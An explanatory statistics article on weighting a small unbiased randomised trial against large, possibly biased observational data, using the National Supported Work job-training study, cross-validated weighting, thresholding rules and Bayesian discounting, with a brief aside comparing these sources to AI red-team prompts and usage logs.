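# Combining a small randomised trial with large observational data, and what this suggests for pooling AI safety test results

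## Trials, observational data and the bias-variance trade-off

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives a treatment. Trials give trustworthy estimates of cause and effect, but they are expensive, so they are often small and their results contain a good deal of random error. Observational data, such as surveys, insurance claims or hospital files, cover cases in which nobody randomised the treatment. They can contain millions of records, but the people who took the treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that distort comparisons between them. Statisticians who want to use both kinds of data on the same treatment have to decide how much weight to give the large and possibly distorted source.

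The standard example is the National Supported Work demonstration, an American job-training programme of the 1970s for people with very poor employment prospects. Its male participants were former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts, and they were randomly assigned to receive training or serve as controls. Most researchers now use a version of the data with 185 trained men and 260 controls, according to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024). In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the controls with men from ordinary surveys, to see whether an analyst without a trial would have reached the same answer. One of those surveys covers 15,922 men.

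*Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both estimates. The trial gives an effect of training on 1978 earnings of $1,794, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of $658. The comparison with the survey men gives −$8,498, with a standard error of $582. Taken at face value, the larger dataset implies that training lowered the men's annual earnings by more than $8,000.

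AI developers have a similar pair of sources in small sets of prompts chosen to provoke failures and very large logs of ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), for example, analyses roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

### Treatment effects and confounding

To say what the two estimates are estimates of, statisticians give each person two potential outcomes. For a man in the training study, Y(1) is what he would earn in 1978 with the training and Y(0) is what he would earn without it. The effect of training on him is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe this number, because each man either trains or does not, and one of the two outcomes never happens. Researchers therefore aim for an average over many people, the average treatment effect:

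ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E stands for the mean over a stated population. The obvious way to estimate it is to subtract the mean earnings of untrained men from the mean earnings of trained men. That difference has two parts:

difference in means = (average effect on the trained) + (gap in Y(0) between trained and untrained)

The second part is how much the two groups would have differed if nobody had trained. Randomisation removes this difference on average, because the better earners are no more likely to be assigned to one group than to the other. Any gap that remains in a particular trial is due to chance, and the standard error accounts for it.

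Nothing removes the gap between the groups in the survey comparison. In 1975, before the training could have had any effect, the men in the trial earned about $1,300 to $1,500 on average, while the men in the survey earned about $13,700. A bad employment record brought men into the programme and also kept their later earnings down. This is confounding, where something affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome, so the comparison mixes its influence with the treatment's. Both comparisons use the same 185 trained men, so subtracting the trial result from the survey result gives a rough size for the distortion, about −$10,300.

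Analysts try to remove confounding by comparing people with similar characteristics. When Yang and colleagues adjust for age, schooling, race, marital status, and earnings and employment in 1974 and 1975, the survey estimate moves from −$8,498 to $1,066, which is not far from the trial's estimate. The same adjustment applied to a second survey gives $4. This kind of adjustment assumes unconfoundedness, which means that treatment is as good as random among people with the same measured characteristics. Data cannot prove this assumption, but analysts can look for signs that it fails. Imbens and Xu reran the analysis with 1975 earnings as the outcome, leaving 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment. Later training cannot have changed those earnings, so a sound method should give an estimate near zero. All the methods they tried gave large negative estimates in the survey data. The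 $1,066 may therefore be close to the trial's estimate partly by luck, and an analyst without a trial could not have known that it was close.

The survey also adds less precision than its size suggests. It has about sixty times as many controls as the trial, but the standard error of the raw comparison falls only from $658 to $582, because all the trained men still come from the same group of 185. Observational data help most when they include many treated people as well as many untreated ones.

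### Right for whom?

The average effect of a treatment can differ between populations. In LaLonde's original sample of 722 men, the estimated effect of training is $886. In the subset of 445 men with recorded 1974 earnings, it is $1,794, although both estimates come from the same randomisation. Imbens and Xu suggest that higher unemployment in the subset may help explain the difference.

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) distinguishes internal from external validity. An estimate is internally valid if it is unbiased for the population that the study's participants represent. It is externally valid if it is also unbiased for another population, such as the patients a clinic will treat. A cancer trial that enrolled no African American patients could be internally valid and still mislead a doctor who treats many African American patients. Trials usually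 have strong internal validity, though dropout can weaken it, and many participants in the job-training study missed their follow-up interviews. Observational data tend to cover a broader population, but their comparisons between treated and untreated people are doubtful. Degtiar and Rose point out that the error from an unrepresentative trial can be larger than the error from confounding in an observational study.

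Whether a source is unbiased depends on the target population. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, mostly target the population behind the observational data, so they must first reweight the trial to resemble it. Yang and colleagues estimate the effect in the trial's own population. The algebra below uses their target, for which the trial estimate has no bias.

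### The best weight when the bias is known

Bias is the gap between an estimator's long-run average and the target quantity, the exact number the estimate is meant to approximate. Variance, the square of the standard error, measures how far single estimates scatter around that long-run average. The usual overall score is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and target. Write m for the estimator's long-run average and θ for the target. Then

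estimate − θ = (estimate − m) + (m − θ)

Square both sides and take the average. The cross term disappears, because the estimate's deviations from its own average cancel out, and what remains is

mean squared error = variance + bias²

A slightly biased estimator can be more accurate than an unbiased one. An estimator that is always off by about 1 is closer to the target, on average, than an unbiased one that typically misses by 2.

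Now take a trial estimate with standard error s and no bias, and an observational estimate with standard error t and a known bias b. Give the observational estimate a weight λ between 0 and 1:

combined estimate = (1 − λ) × trial + λ × observational

The bias of the combination is λb. If the two sources have independent errors, its variance is (1 − λ)²s² + λ²t². Adding the squared bias gives

MSE(λ) = (1 − λ)²s² + λ²(t² + b²)

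This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − λ)s² + 2λ(t² + b²) = 0, so λ* = s² / (s² + t² + b²)

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general version that allows the two sources' errors to be correlated, as they are when both comparisons use the same trained men. If the two estimates have covariance c, the best weight becomes (s² − c) / (s² + t² + b² − 2c).

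Suppose s = 2, t = 0.1 and b = 1. Then λ* = 4 / 5.01, so the observational data gets about 0.80 of the weight. The mean squared error is then about 0.81, against 4 for the trial alone and 1.01 for the observational data alone. Even a noisy trial is worth including, since giving it a fifth of the weight cuts the mean squared error by about a fifth compared with using the observational data alone.

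The result depends heavily on the bias, b. The table varies b and keeps s = 2 and t = 0.1. Its fourth column gives the error for an analyst who believes that b is 1 and so uses a weight of 0.80, whatever the true value of b. The trial alone has an error of 4 in every row.

| True bias b | Best weight λ* | MSE at the best weight | MSE at a fixed weight of 0.80 | MSE, observational data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
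| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 3.45 | 16.17 | 25.01 |

With the right weight, the combined estimate has a smaller error than the trial in every row, but its advantage shrinks as the bias grows. With the weight fixed at 0.80, its error exceeds the trial's once b passes about 2.4, and is four times the trial's at b = 5.

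In practice, nobody knows b. Analysts can estimate s and t from the spread of the data, but the spread doesn't show how biased a sample is. Making the survey a hundred times larger would cut its standard error to about a tenth but leave the confounding unchanged. In the example, an infinitely large survey would reduce t to zero but lower the best achievable error only from 0.81 to 0.80.

Subtracting the trial estimate from the observational one gives an estimate of the bias, b. But Oberst and colleagues observe that with independent sources this difference has variance s² + t², so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the treatment effect itself. In the example, the difference has a standard error of about 2, while the bias is 1. In the job-training data, the gap before adjustment is −$10,300, which is far too large to be chance. After adjustment, the gap is about −$700, roughly the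 size of either estimate's standard error, and could be bias, chance or both.

### Cross-validation in its ordinary use

Yang and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which statisticians developed for a different purpose, choosing between prediction models. Suppose an analyst predicts a man's earnings by averaging the earnings of the n men on file who are most similar to him in age, schooling and work history. Choosing the n with the lowest error on the men already on file would be a mistake, because with n = 1 every man is his own closest match. The error is then exactly zero, but predictions for new men are poor. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that, more generally, noise in the data influences both the fitted model and its score on those data, so the score comes out too good.

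A fresh dataset would give an honest score. Without one, the analyst can hold back part of the existing data, an idea that Lei traces to work by Larson in 1931. K-fold cross-validation holds back each part in turn:

1. Split the records into K equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, fit the model on the other K − 1 folds, and measure its prediction error on the fold set aside.
3. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, and average the K errors.
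4. Do this for every candidate value of n, keep the value with the lowest average error, and refit the model with that value on all the records.

With 1,000 records, five folds and ten candidate values, each fit uses 800 records and is scored on the other 200. The whole search takes 50 fits and one final refit. Five and ten folds are the popular choices, according to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024). The book also notes that the score estimates the fitting procedure's average error over possible training sets, not the error of the final model. The estimate tends to be slightly high because each fit uses fewer records than the final refit.

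The method works well in practice, but its theoretical foundations are weak. Another textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), calls the standard procedure a heuristic without theoretical guarantees and notes that one can construct examples where it fails. The method is known to be less reliable when candidates perform almost equally well. If one candidate is only slightly more complicated than the best one, the true difference between them can be about as small as the noise in their scores, and Lei notes that the chance of picking the wrong one then need not shrink to zero as the data grow. This mistake usually matters little for prediction, because two models that close predict almost equally well.

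Predictions are easier to check than estimates of causal effects, because each record in the held-out fold includes the man's actual earnings. No record anywhere includes a treatment effect, so Yang and colleagues have to score each candidate weight against an estimate of the effect from the held-out part of the trial.

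## How cross-validation chooses the weight

The simplest version of the method that Yang and colleagues first posted in November 2025 estimates a single mean. The two job-training comparisons use the same trained men, so they differ only in their estimate of one mean, which is what men in the trial's population would have earned on average without training. The trial's 260 controls earned about $4,600 on average, which is an unbiased but noisy estimate. The men in the large survey earned about $14,800 on average, which is a precise estimate for a different group of men.

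The method mixes the two means and lets the trial data decide the proportions:

1. Split the trial's controls at random into K folds. Leave the observational data whole.
2. Set one fold aside. Take the mean of the other K − 1 folds and mix it with the observational mean, giving the observational mean a weight of λ.
3. Subtract this mix from the mean of the fold set aside, and square the result.
4. Do the same for every fold and average the K squares. This average is the score for λ.
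5. Find the λ with the lowest score, and use it to mix the mean of the whole trial with the observational mean.

Write A for the trial mean, Aₖ for the mean of fold k, A₋ₖ for the mean of all the other folds, and O for the observational mean. The score is

CV(λ) = average over k of (Aₖ − [(1 − λ)A₋ₖ + λO])²

The observational data enter every round in full, but nothing is ever scored against them.

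### Why a noisy fold is good enough

With five folds, each held-out mean is computed from a fifth of the trial, so its standard error is about 2.2 times that of the whole trial's mean. Cross-validation can still use these noisy means to choose a weight, because the noise in the held-out fold adds the same amount, on average, to the score of every λ.

To see this, treat the held-out mean as the target plus a random error. The error is independent of the other folds and, if the two sources share no records, of the observational data too. When the difference is squared and averaged over many possible trials, the cross term disappears, as it did in the split of mean squared error into variance and squared bias. What remains is

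long-run average of CV(λ) = Ks² + mean squared error of the mix

where s is the standard error of the full trial mean. The first term does not contain λ, so the λ that minimises the average score also minimises the mean squared error of the mix.

Cross-validation targets a weight that favours the observational data slightly more than the ideal weight does, because the mix in step 2 uses only K − 1 of the K folds, which makes its trial part noisier than the full trial mean. In the earlier example, with s = 2, an observational standard error t of 0.1 and a bias b of 1, the ideal weight is 0.80 and five-fold cross-validation targets 0.83.

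The argument depends on the trial being unbiased. If the trial were biased, its held-out folds would be biased too, and the score would measure distance from the wrong number. Adding folds or observational records would not reveal the bias.

### A formula for the weight

In this simple version, a few lines of algebra give the value of λ at the minimum, so there is no need to search for it. Yang and colleagues use the same algebra as a step in an appendix proof.

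Suppose the folds are of equal size, so that the K fold means average to A. Taking fold k out moves the mean of the rest slightly the other way:

A₋ₖ = A − (Aₖ − A)/(K − 1)

Let D = O − A be the gap between the two sources. Substituting both expressions into the difference that the method squares gives

Aₖ − [(1 − λ)A₋ₖ + λO] = ((K − λ)/(K − 1)) × (Aₖ − A) − λD

Now square this and average over the folds. The cross term vanishes because the deviations Aₖ − A add up to zero. Write V for the average of (Aₖ − A)², which measures how much the fold means scatter around the trial mean. Then

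CV(λ) = V × ((K − λ)/(K − 1))² + λ²D²

The first term falls as λ rises, because relying less on the other folds means taking on less of their noise. The second term rises with λ, and rises faster when the sources are further apart. Setting the slope to zero gives

λ = KV / ((K − 1)²D² + V)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the method uses 1.

Suppose a trial has five folds with means of 8.5, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11.5. The trial mean is 10, V is 1, and the observational mean is 11. When the last fold is set aside, the other four average 9.625. Mixing that average with the observational mean at λ = 0.5 gives a prediction of 10.31, which is about 1.19 below the held-out mean of 11.5. Averaging the squared errors over all five folds gives a score of 1.52. The trial alone (λ = 0) scores 1.56, and the observational data alone (λ = 1) scores 2.00. The lowest score is 1.47, at λ = 0.29. The curve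 is quite flat between 0 and 0.5, so a different random split of the same trial could move the minimum a good deal.

The next table keeps the trial as it is and changes only the observational mean.

| Observational mean | Gap D | Weight λ | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 10.4 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.29 | 10.29 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.08 | 10.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.003 | 10.03 |

For the 10.4 row, the formula gives a weight of 1.40, which the method reduces to 1. As the observational mean moves further from the trial mean, the weight falls faster than the gap grows, so the most discrepant source changes the estimate least.

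The same algebra keeps the combined estimate within √(V/(K − 1)) of the trial mean, whatever the observational data. When the gap D is no larger than this limit, the weight λ is 1 and the estimate moves by the whole gap. When D is larger, λ is below 1 and the estimate moves by λD, which shrinks as D grows. In the example the limit is 0.5, and an observational mean of 9.5 or 10.5 would reach it.

This limit is roughly one standard error of the trial. Each fold mean has a variance of Ks², so V, which measures the scatter of the K fold means around their own average, has a long-run average of (K − 1)s². Dividing V by K − 1 therefore gives an unbiased estimate of s², but a rough one with only five folds. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the limit then falls between about 0.4 and 1.5 true standard errors in nine trials out of ten. Using more folds makes the estimate less variable. In their simulations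 without covariates, Yang and colleagues make every trial record its own fold, which also removes the dependence on a random split.

### How close this comes to the ideal weight

The ideal weight, when the bias is known and the sources are independent, is s² / (s² + t² + b²). The cross-validated weight turns out to be an estimate of nearly the same thing. Write ŝ² for V/(K − 1), the trial's own estimate of its variance, and rearrange the formula:

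λ = ŝ² / [(1 − 1/K)D² + ŝ²/K]

With many folds, cross-validation chooses a weight close to ŝ²/D². The gap D has mean b and variance s² + t², so the long-run average of D² is s² + t² + b², the denominator of the ideal weight. Cross-validation replaces this unknown denominator with the single value of D² that the analyst observed.

One squared gap is a very noisy estimate. In the example with s = 2, t = 0.1 and b = 1, the ideal weight on the observational data is 0.80. An analyst using many folds gives those data full weight whenever the gap is 2 or less in either direction, which happens in about 62% of trials. In the rest, the weight is lower. A trial error of one and a half standard errors can produce a gap of 4, which reduces the weight to 0.25. The weight chosen in a single study can therefore be far from the ideal, even though it is roughly right on average.

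The formula does not include the number of observational records. A larger dataset tends to get more weight only because its mean has less random error, and so tends to fall closer to the trial mean when there is no bias. Ten hospital files whose average happened to fall within one standard error of the trial mean would get a weight of 1, the same as ten million files with that average. The analyst has to notice when a dataset is this small, since the method does not adjust for it.

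The weight depends somewhat on the number of folds. With ŝ at 0.5 and the gap at 1, it is 0.40 with two folds, 0.29 with five and 0.25 with very many. With fewer folds, each round fits to less of the trial data, which makes the observational data look more useful than they are when combined with the full trial.

### Fitting a model to the observational data

Comparing raw means wastes the survey's data on each man's age, schooling and past earnings. The fuller version of the method fits a regression to the observational data and lets the trial influence only the treatment effect in that regression.

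It helps to see the simple mix as the answer to a minimisation problem. The number m that minimises

(1 − λ)(m − A)² + λ(m − O)²

is (1 − λ)A + λO. Each squared term is a loss, a penalty for disagreeing with one source, and λ divides the emphasis between them. Yang and colleagues keep this structure but replace the observational loss with one for a whole model.

In the linear case, the model predicts the outcome Yᵢ of person i as βWᵢ + γ·Zᵢ. Here Wᵢ is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, Zᵢ lists the person's other characteristics (covariates) along with a constant, and β is the treatment effect. Let A now stand for the trial's estimate of that effect. For each λ, the method chooses β and γ to minimise

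(1 − λ)(β − A)² + λ × average over observational records of (Yᵢ − βWᵢ − γ·Zᵢ)²

The trial part contains β but not γ, so it penalises a treatment effect that differs from the trial's, but only the observational data inform the estimated influence of age or schooling on earnings.

Setting the slopes to zero produces a set of linear equations. Put the coefficients in one list a = (β, γ). Let X be the table with one row (Wᵢ, Zᵢ) per observational record, X′ its transpose, Y the list of outcomes, N the number of observational records, and e the list (1, 0, …, 0), which picks out β. Then a solves

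[(1 − λ)ee′ + (λ/N)X′X] a = (1 − λ)Ae + (λ/N)X′Y

At λ = 1, the equations give ordinary regression on the observational data. At λ = 0, they fix β at A and leave γ undetermined. For values in between, the trial adds one term that pulls the first coefficient, β, toward A. The sums over the observational records, X′X and X′Y, are the same in every round, so a program can compute them just once, even for a large dataset. With five folds and fifty candidate values of λ, it then has to solve 250 small systems of equations and do one final fit.

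As before, cross-validation holds out each fold in turn. The analyst estimates the effect from the rest of the trial, solves the equations to get β, and compares β with the effect estimated in the held-out fold. Every fold needs both treated and untreated people. In the job-training trial, five equal folds would each contain 37 trained men and 52 controls, and an estimate from one fold would have a standard error of nearly $1,500.

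The trial estimate can be a plain difference in means or something more refined. In their simulations with covariates, Yang and colleagues use augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). This method uses a model to predict each person's outcome with and without treatment, then corrects the average using the model's errors on the observed outcomes. Each error is divided by the probability of the treatment that person received. Because these probabilities are known in a trial, a poor prediction model makes the estimate less precise but not inconsistent.

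### What λ means in the linear version

Once a model is used, λ is no longer the observational source's share of the final estimate. In the job-training data with no covariates, the large survey gets an average λ of 0.3. If that were its share, the estimate would fall by about $3,000, but Yang and colleagues report that it falls only from $1,794 to $1,740.

The reason is that the regression's average error hardly depends on β when few people are treated. Fix β at some value and refit all the other coefficients. The observational loss is then a constant plus q(β − O)², where O is the effect that the observational regression would give alone. The factor q is the variance of treatment that remains after predicting it from the other characteristics. Minimising the combined loss now gives a weighted average of A and O, in which the observational share is

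w = λq / (1 − λ + λq)

Trained men make up little more than 1% of the survey comparison, so q is about 0.011. A λ of 0.3 gives the survey a share of just under 0.005, and that share of the $10,292 gap is about $50. The two sources get equal shares when λ is about 0.989. In a search of this dataset over fifty evenly spaced values of λ, the last step takes the survey's share from about 0.35 to 1. A finer grid near 1, or a search over w itself, avoids this jump.

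The earlier formula still applies if the trial estimate is a difference in means and the folds are balanced, except that it now gives the share w. With K = 5, a trial standard error of $658 and a gap of $10,292, it predicts that the survey will lower the estimate by about $53, and the published drop is $54. For the second survey, where the unadjusted comparison gives −$15,205, it predicts a drop of $32, and the published drop is $33. The limit of about one trial standard error also still applies.

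In this application, however, the survey comparison gets more weight than it should. All 185 trained men appear in both sources, including the 37 in whichever fold the analyst sets aside. The held-out estimate and the survey estimate therefore share some of their errors, which violates an assumption in the argument for cross-validation. Also, most of the trial's standard error comes from variation in the trained men's earnings. V includes this variation even though the survey's larger control group cannot reduce it.

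A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Almost all of the survey comparison's standard error of $582 comes from the trained men. Removing it from the trial's standard error of $658 leaves about $310 for the trial's controls (658² − 582² ≈ 307²). Suppose untrained earnings in another survey differed from the trial's figure by $500. That survey would get a share of 1 if scored on the treatment effect, since $500 is less than $658, but about 0.43 if scored on the control mean alone, as in the simple version. With a gap of $10,000 the difference is harmless because both shares are tiny, but with a well-adjusted survey it can matter. Excluding the held-out trained men from the survey comparison in each round would fix the problem.

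### Other models and the losses they allow

The general version of the procedure can fit any model to the observational data, not only a linear regression, as long as the model has a finite number of parameters and the treatment effect is a linear function of them. There is usually no formula for the solution, so a standard optimiser finds it step by step.

The proofs require the observational loss to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so that it has one well-defined minimum, and to have three derivatives, with limits on the second and third. Squared error meets these conditions, as does ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. The lasso and the elastic net, a blend of ridge and lasso, fail because the lasso penalty is on absolute size, which has a kink at zero. The Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared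 error does, also fails because it has no second derivative where it changes form. Yang and colleagues impose these conditions to make the theory tractable and think that breaking them in practice is "unlikely to result in catastrophic failure".

The linearity condition is the harder one to meet for yes-or-no outcomes. Analysts often model these with logistic regression, whose treatment coefficient is a change in log-odds. The average effect on the probability is a nonlinear function of all the coefficients, so the general version, as the paper states it, doesn't cover it. It does cover a linear model of the probability, but such a model sometimes predicts values below 0 or above 1.

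### Descent from stacking

Statisticians had long used cross-validation to set weights before anyone applied it to combining a trial with a survey. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training several prediction models on part of a dataset and feeding their predictions into a second model, which learns to correct and combine them. Theoretical work published in 2007 showed that this approach is optimal in large samples and gave it a second name, "super learner", according to *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (2022).

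A modern super learner chooses the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that give the combined predictions the lowest cross-validated error. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) describes a theoretical guarantee for cross-validation when it selects from a finite list of candidate weightings. The selected weighting has an average excess prediction error close to that of the oracle, the candidate with the lowest true error, apart from a remainder that shrinks like log n / n as the number of records n grows.

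For a single mean, the method of Yang and colleagues is a simple case of stacking in which the two "models" are constants, the trial mean and the observational mean. The squared distance from a guess to a fold's mean equals the average squared distance from the guess to the individual outcomes in that fold, minus a term that does not depend on the guess. Scoring λ on fold means therefore selects the same weight as scoring it on each held-out man's earnings.

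The two approaches start to differ when the target is a treatment effect, because a model can predict outcomes well and still get the effect badly wrong. In the large survey comparison, where q is 0.011, an error of $1,000 in β raises the average squared prediction error by only about 11,000 after the other coefficients adjust. If the model's typical error were $7,000, this would raise the typical error by less than a dollar. A super learner trained on those records would therefore have almost no basis for favouring a model with the right effect. It would also be validated on the wrong population, since ordinary cross-validation estimates performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data, and here nearly all of the training data come from men in the survey.

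Yang and colleagues therefore choose λ by scoring only β, and only against the trial, rather than by predictive fit. The super learner's guarantee concerns prediction error, so it no longer applies, and they have to prove their own error bound.

### What the method assumes

The method makes the usual assumptions about the trial: participants are drawn independently from some population, treatment is assigned at random (possibly with probabilities that depend on recorded characteristics), and everyone has some chance of being treated and of not being treated. The aim is to estimate the average treatment effect in that population.

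The method assumes much less about the observational data. These records can come from a different population than the trial's and list different characteristics. The trial can also have recorded no characteristics, since it contributes only an estimated effect. The observational model can be wrong. The observational records also don't need to be independent of each other. Data from a survey of whole families or a hospital file with repeat visits would normally need adjusted standard errors, but the choice of λ doesn't use the observational standard error.

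The analyst also does not have to describe the bias or put a limit on it. Unmeasured confounding, a badly chosen regression and a real difference in how the treatment works on the survey men all contribute to a single gap between the sources. The method cannot separate them, but this does not matter as long as the trial's population is the one of interest.

That condition matters more than it might seem. In the earlier example, the trial mean is 10 and the observational mean is 12. If a ministry wants the figure for the whole country, and the observational data represent the country without bias, the right answer is 12. Cross-validation gives the observational data a weight of only 0.08 and returns 10.15, because every held-out fold comes from the same unrepresentative trial. A larger trial would bring the result even closer to 10.

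Yang and colleagues note that changing the cross-validation objective would make the method target another population. The held-out estimates would then have to be unbiased for that population, for example by giving more weight to trial participants who resemble its members. This requires that the trial recorded the characteristics on which the treatment effect depends and enrolled at least some people of every relevant kind.

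## Other rules for combining the two sources

Cross-validation needs the individual trial records because it splits them into folds. Several other rules need only the two estimates and their standard errors, so an analyst can apply them to published results. Most of these rules start from the difference between the estimates, D = O − A, but use it in different ways.

Suppose a small trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, with a standard error s of 2. Hospital records give an estimate of 14 points for the same population, with a standard error t of 1. If the sources are independent, the 4-point gap between the estimates has a standard error of g = √(s² + t²), or about 2.24. The gap is then about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to bias or chance.

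### Rules that use the size of the gap

Precision weighting ignores the gap and sets the bias to zero in the formula for the ideal weight:

λ = s² / (s² + t²)

Here λ is 0.80 and the combined estimate is 13.2. If the records are unbiased, no other fixed weight does better. If they have a bias of b, the combined estimate has a bias of λb, which has no upper limit. Collecting more hospital records then increases this bias, because a smaller t pushes λ towards 1.

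In test-then-pool, the analyst uses precision weighting unless the gap exceeds 1.96g, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. If it does, the analyst uses the trial alone. In the example the cutoff is 4.38, so with a gap of 4 the analyst pools and the estimate is again 13.2. If the records had given 15 instead of 14, the estimate would have dropped to 10. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small trial often lacks the power to detect bias, so the analyst pools when they should not. In the example, even if the true bias were 4, twice the trial's standard error, the gap would stay under the cutoff in about 57% of trials.

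Soft thresholding removes the sudden drop. It treats only the part of the gap beyond a cutoff of hg as bias, subtracts that part from the observational estimate, and applies precision weighting to the result:

estimate = A + λD if the gap is at most hg, and A ± λhg if it is larger

The sign in the second case is the sign of D. With h = 1.96, the estimate can move at most 3.5 points from the trial, and it stays 3.5 points away however biased the records become. Oberst and colleagues show that the rule's error therefore never returns to that of the trial alone as the bias grows, whereas the error of test-then-pool does.

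Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, choose the cutoff by comparing the analyst with an oracle who knows how large the bias could be. For each possible bias, they work out how far the analyst's mean squared error exceeds the oracle's in percentage terms, and they look for the rule whose worst percentage is smallest. The exact answer requires a numerical table, but soft thresholding comes close to it. For independent sources, the cutoff is roughly

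h = 0.45 − 0.24 × ln(t² / (s² + t²))

In the blood-pressure example h is 0.84, which limits the shift to 1.5 points and gives an estimate of 11.5.

This rule can produce large errors when the observational source is far more precise than the trial. Trusting such a source would greatly reduce the error if it were unbiased, so a rule that minimises regret has to move the estimate towards it. When the bias is huge, the estimate is the trial's plus a constant shift, and its mean squared error is (1 + λh²) times the trial's. That is 1.6 times in the example, but about three times if t is 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues suggest capping the worst-case error in such cases. They find that a cap 50% above the error of the trial alone still allows large gains when the bias is small.

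Oberst and colleagues use no cutoff. They put the squared gap into the formula for the ideal weight in place of the unknown squared bias:

λ = s² / (D² + s² + t²)

The squared gap already contains the noise of both sources, so the denominator includes that noise twice. This makes the rule cautious, and its weight never exceeds the precision weight. For independent sources, the rule is algebraically the same as one the economists de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille proposed in 2020.

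In the table, the trial result stays at 10 while the result from the hospital records varies. The last row uses the cross-validated weight with very many folds.

| Rule | Records give 11 | Records give 14 | Records give 15 | Records give 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting | 10.8 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Test-then-pool | 10.8 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Soft threshold, h = 1.96 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
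| Adaptive soft threshold | 10.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Squared gap in place of squared bias | 10.7 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Cross-validation | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.2 |

The rules give similar estimates when the trial and the records agree. When the records give 14, the estimates range from 10.8 to 13.2, a spread wider than the trial's standard error. We cannot tell from the data which rule is best, because that depends on the true bias in the records.

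Armstrong and colleagues find a similar spread in a real case, although there the two estimates come from different analyses of the same data. In one analysis, an additional newspaper raised voter turnout in American counties by an estimated 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. A more precise analysis, which makes stronger assumptions, gives 0.26 with a standard error of 0.09. The gap is about 1.75 standard errors. Testing with the usual cutoff of 1.96 gives an estimate of 0.24, after allowing for the correlation between the two analyses. The cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret for such a test is 1.43, which gives 0.43. The adaptive soft threshold gives 0.36.

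### Shrinkage across several groups

Rosenman and colleagues developed a rule for trials that estimate effects in several strata, such as age groups. For a single effect, the rule gives the records a weight of s²/D², which is also the weight that cross-validation gives with very many folds. The analyst has to cap this weight at 1. Without the cap, if the trial gave 10 with s = 2 and the records gave 10.1, the weight would be 400 and the combined estimate would be 50.

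With several strata, the same reasoning gives a common weight:

λ = (sum of the strata's s²) / (sum of the strata's D²)

A sum of many squared gaps is much steadier than a single one, so chance affects this weight less. The approach draws on Charles Stein's 1956 result that, with three or more means to estimate, some shrinkage rules have a lower total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are.

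Oberst and colleagues stress that this guarantee covers total error, not the error in any particular stratum. Suppose four age groups each have a trial standard error of 2, and the gaps are 1, −1, 2 and 6. The common weight is 16/42, or 0.38, which moves the estimate for the last group by 2.3 points. A weight calculated for that group alone would be 0.11 and would move its estimate by 0.7 points. A health ministry that cares about total error might accept the larger shift, but a doctor who treats only patients in the last group might not.

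### Discounted outside data in drug trials

Medical statisticians often combine sources with Bayesian methods. They express what they knew before the trial as a probability distribution, the prior, and update it with the trial data to get the posterior. The outside data often cover only untreated patients, whom the statisticians add to the trial's control group as "external controls".

A power prior discounts the outside data by raising their likelihood, the probability of those data given the unknown mean, to a power a between 0 and 1:

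prior ∝ (likelihood of the outside data)ᵃ × initial prior

Each outside patient then counts as a fraction a of a trial patient. If the estimates follow bell curves and the initial prior is very wide, the outside source gets a weight of

λ = as² / (as² + t²)

With a = 1, this is precision weighting. In the blood-pressure example, a = 0.5 gives the records a weight of 0.67, and a = 0.1 gives them 0.29. A very large dataset needs a much steeper discount. If the records had a standard error of 0.1, their weight would still be 0.98 at a = 0.1, and a would have to fall to 1/400 for the trial to count equally.

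The analyst could treat a as another unknown and let the data determine it. Zhu and colleagues report that this works poorly, because the data contain very little information about a. Commensurate priors have a similar weakness. They pull the trial's control mean towards the outside mean by an amount that depends on how much the two populations vary, and two datasets give only one comparison for estimating that variation. Elastic priors avoid the problem by making the discount an explicit function of how similar the data look, but the analyst then has to choose and defend that function.

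A mixture prior combines a distribution taken from the outside data with a very wide one and gives each a prior probability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes this as a way to borrow less when the sources conflict. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, argue that the borrowing is not truly adaptive because the analyst fixes the mixture in advance.

The arithmetic supports part of each view. In this example, the hospital records and a wide distribution with a standard deviation of 20 have equal prior probability, and both are centred on the records' estimate. The combined estimate is 12.1 when the records give 14 and 10.2 when they give 30, so the records lose influence as the gap between the two sources grows. But if the wide distribution has a standard deviation of 200, the first estimate rises from 12.1 to 13.0. A very wide distribution makes any particular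 trial result improbable, so the records look more credible by comparison. Choosing a very wide distribution to express ignorance can therefore increase borrowing from the records.

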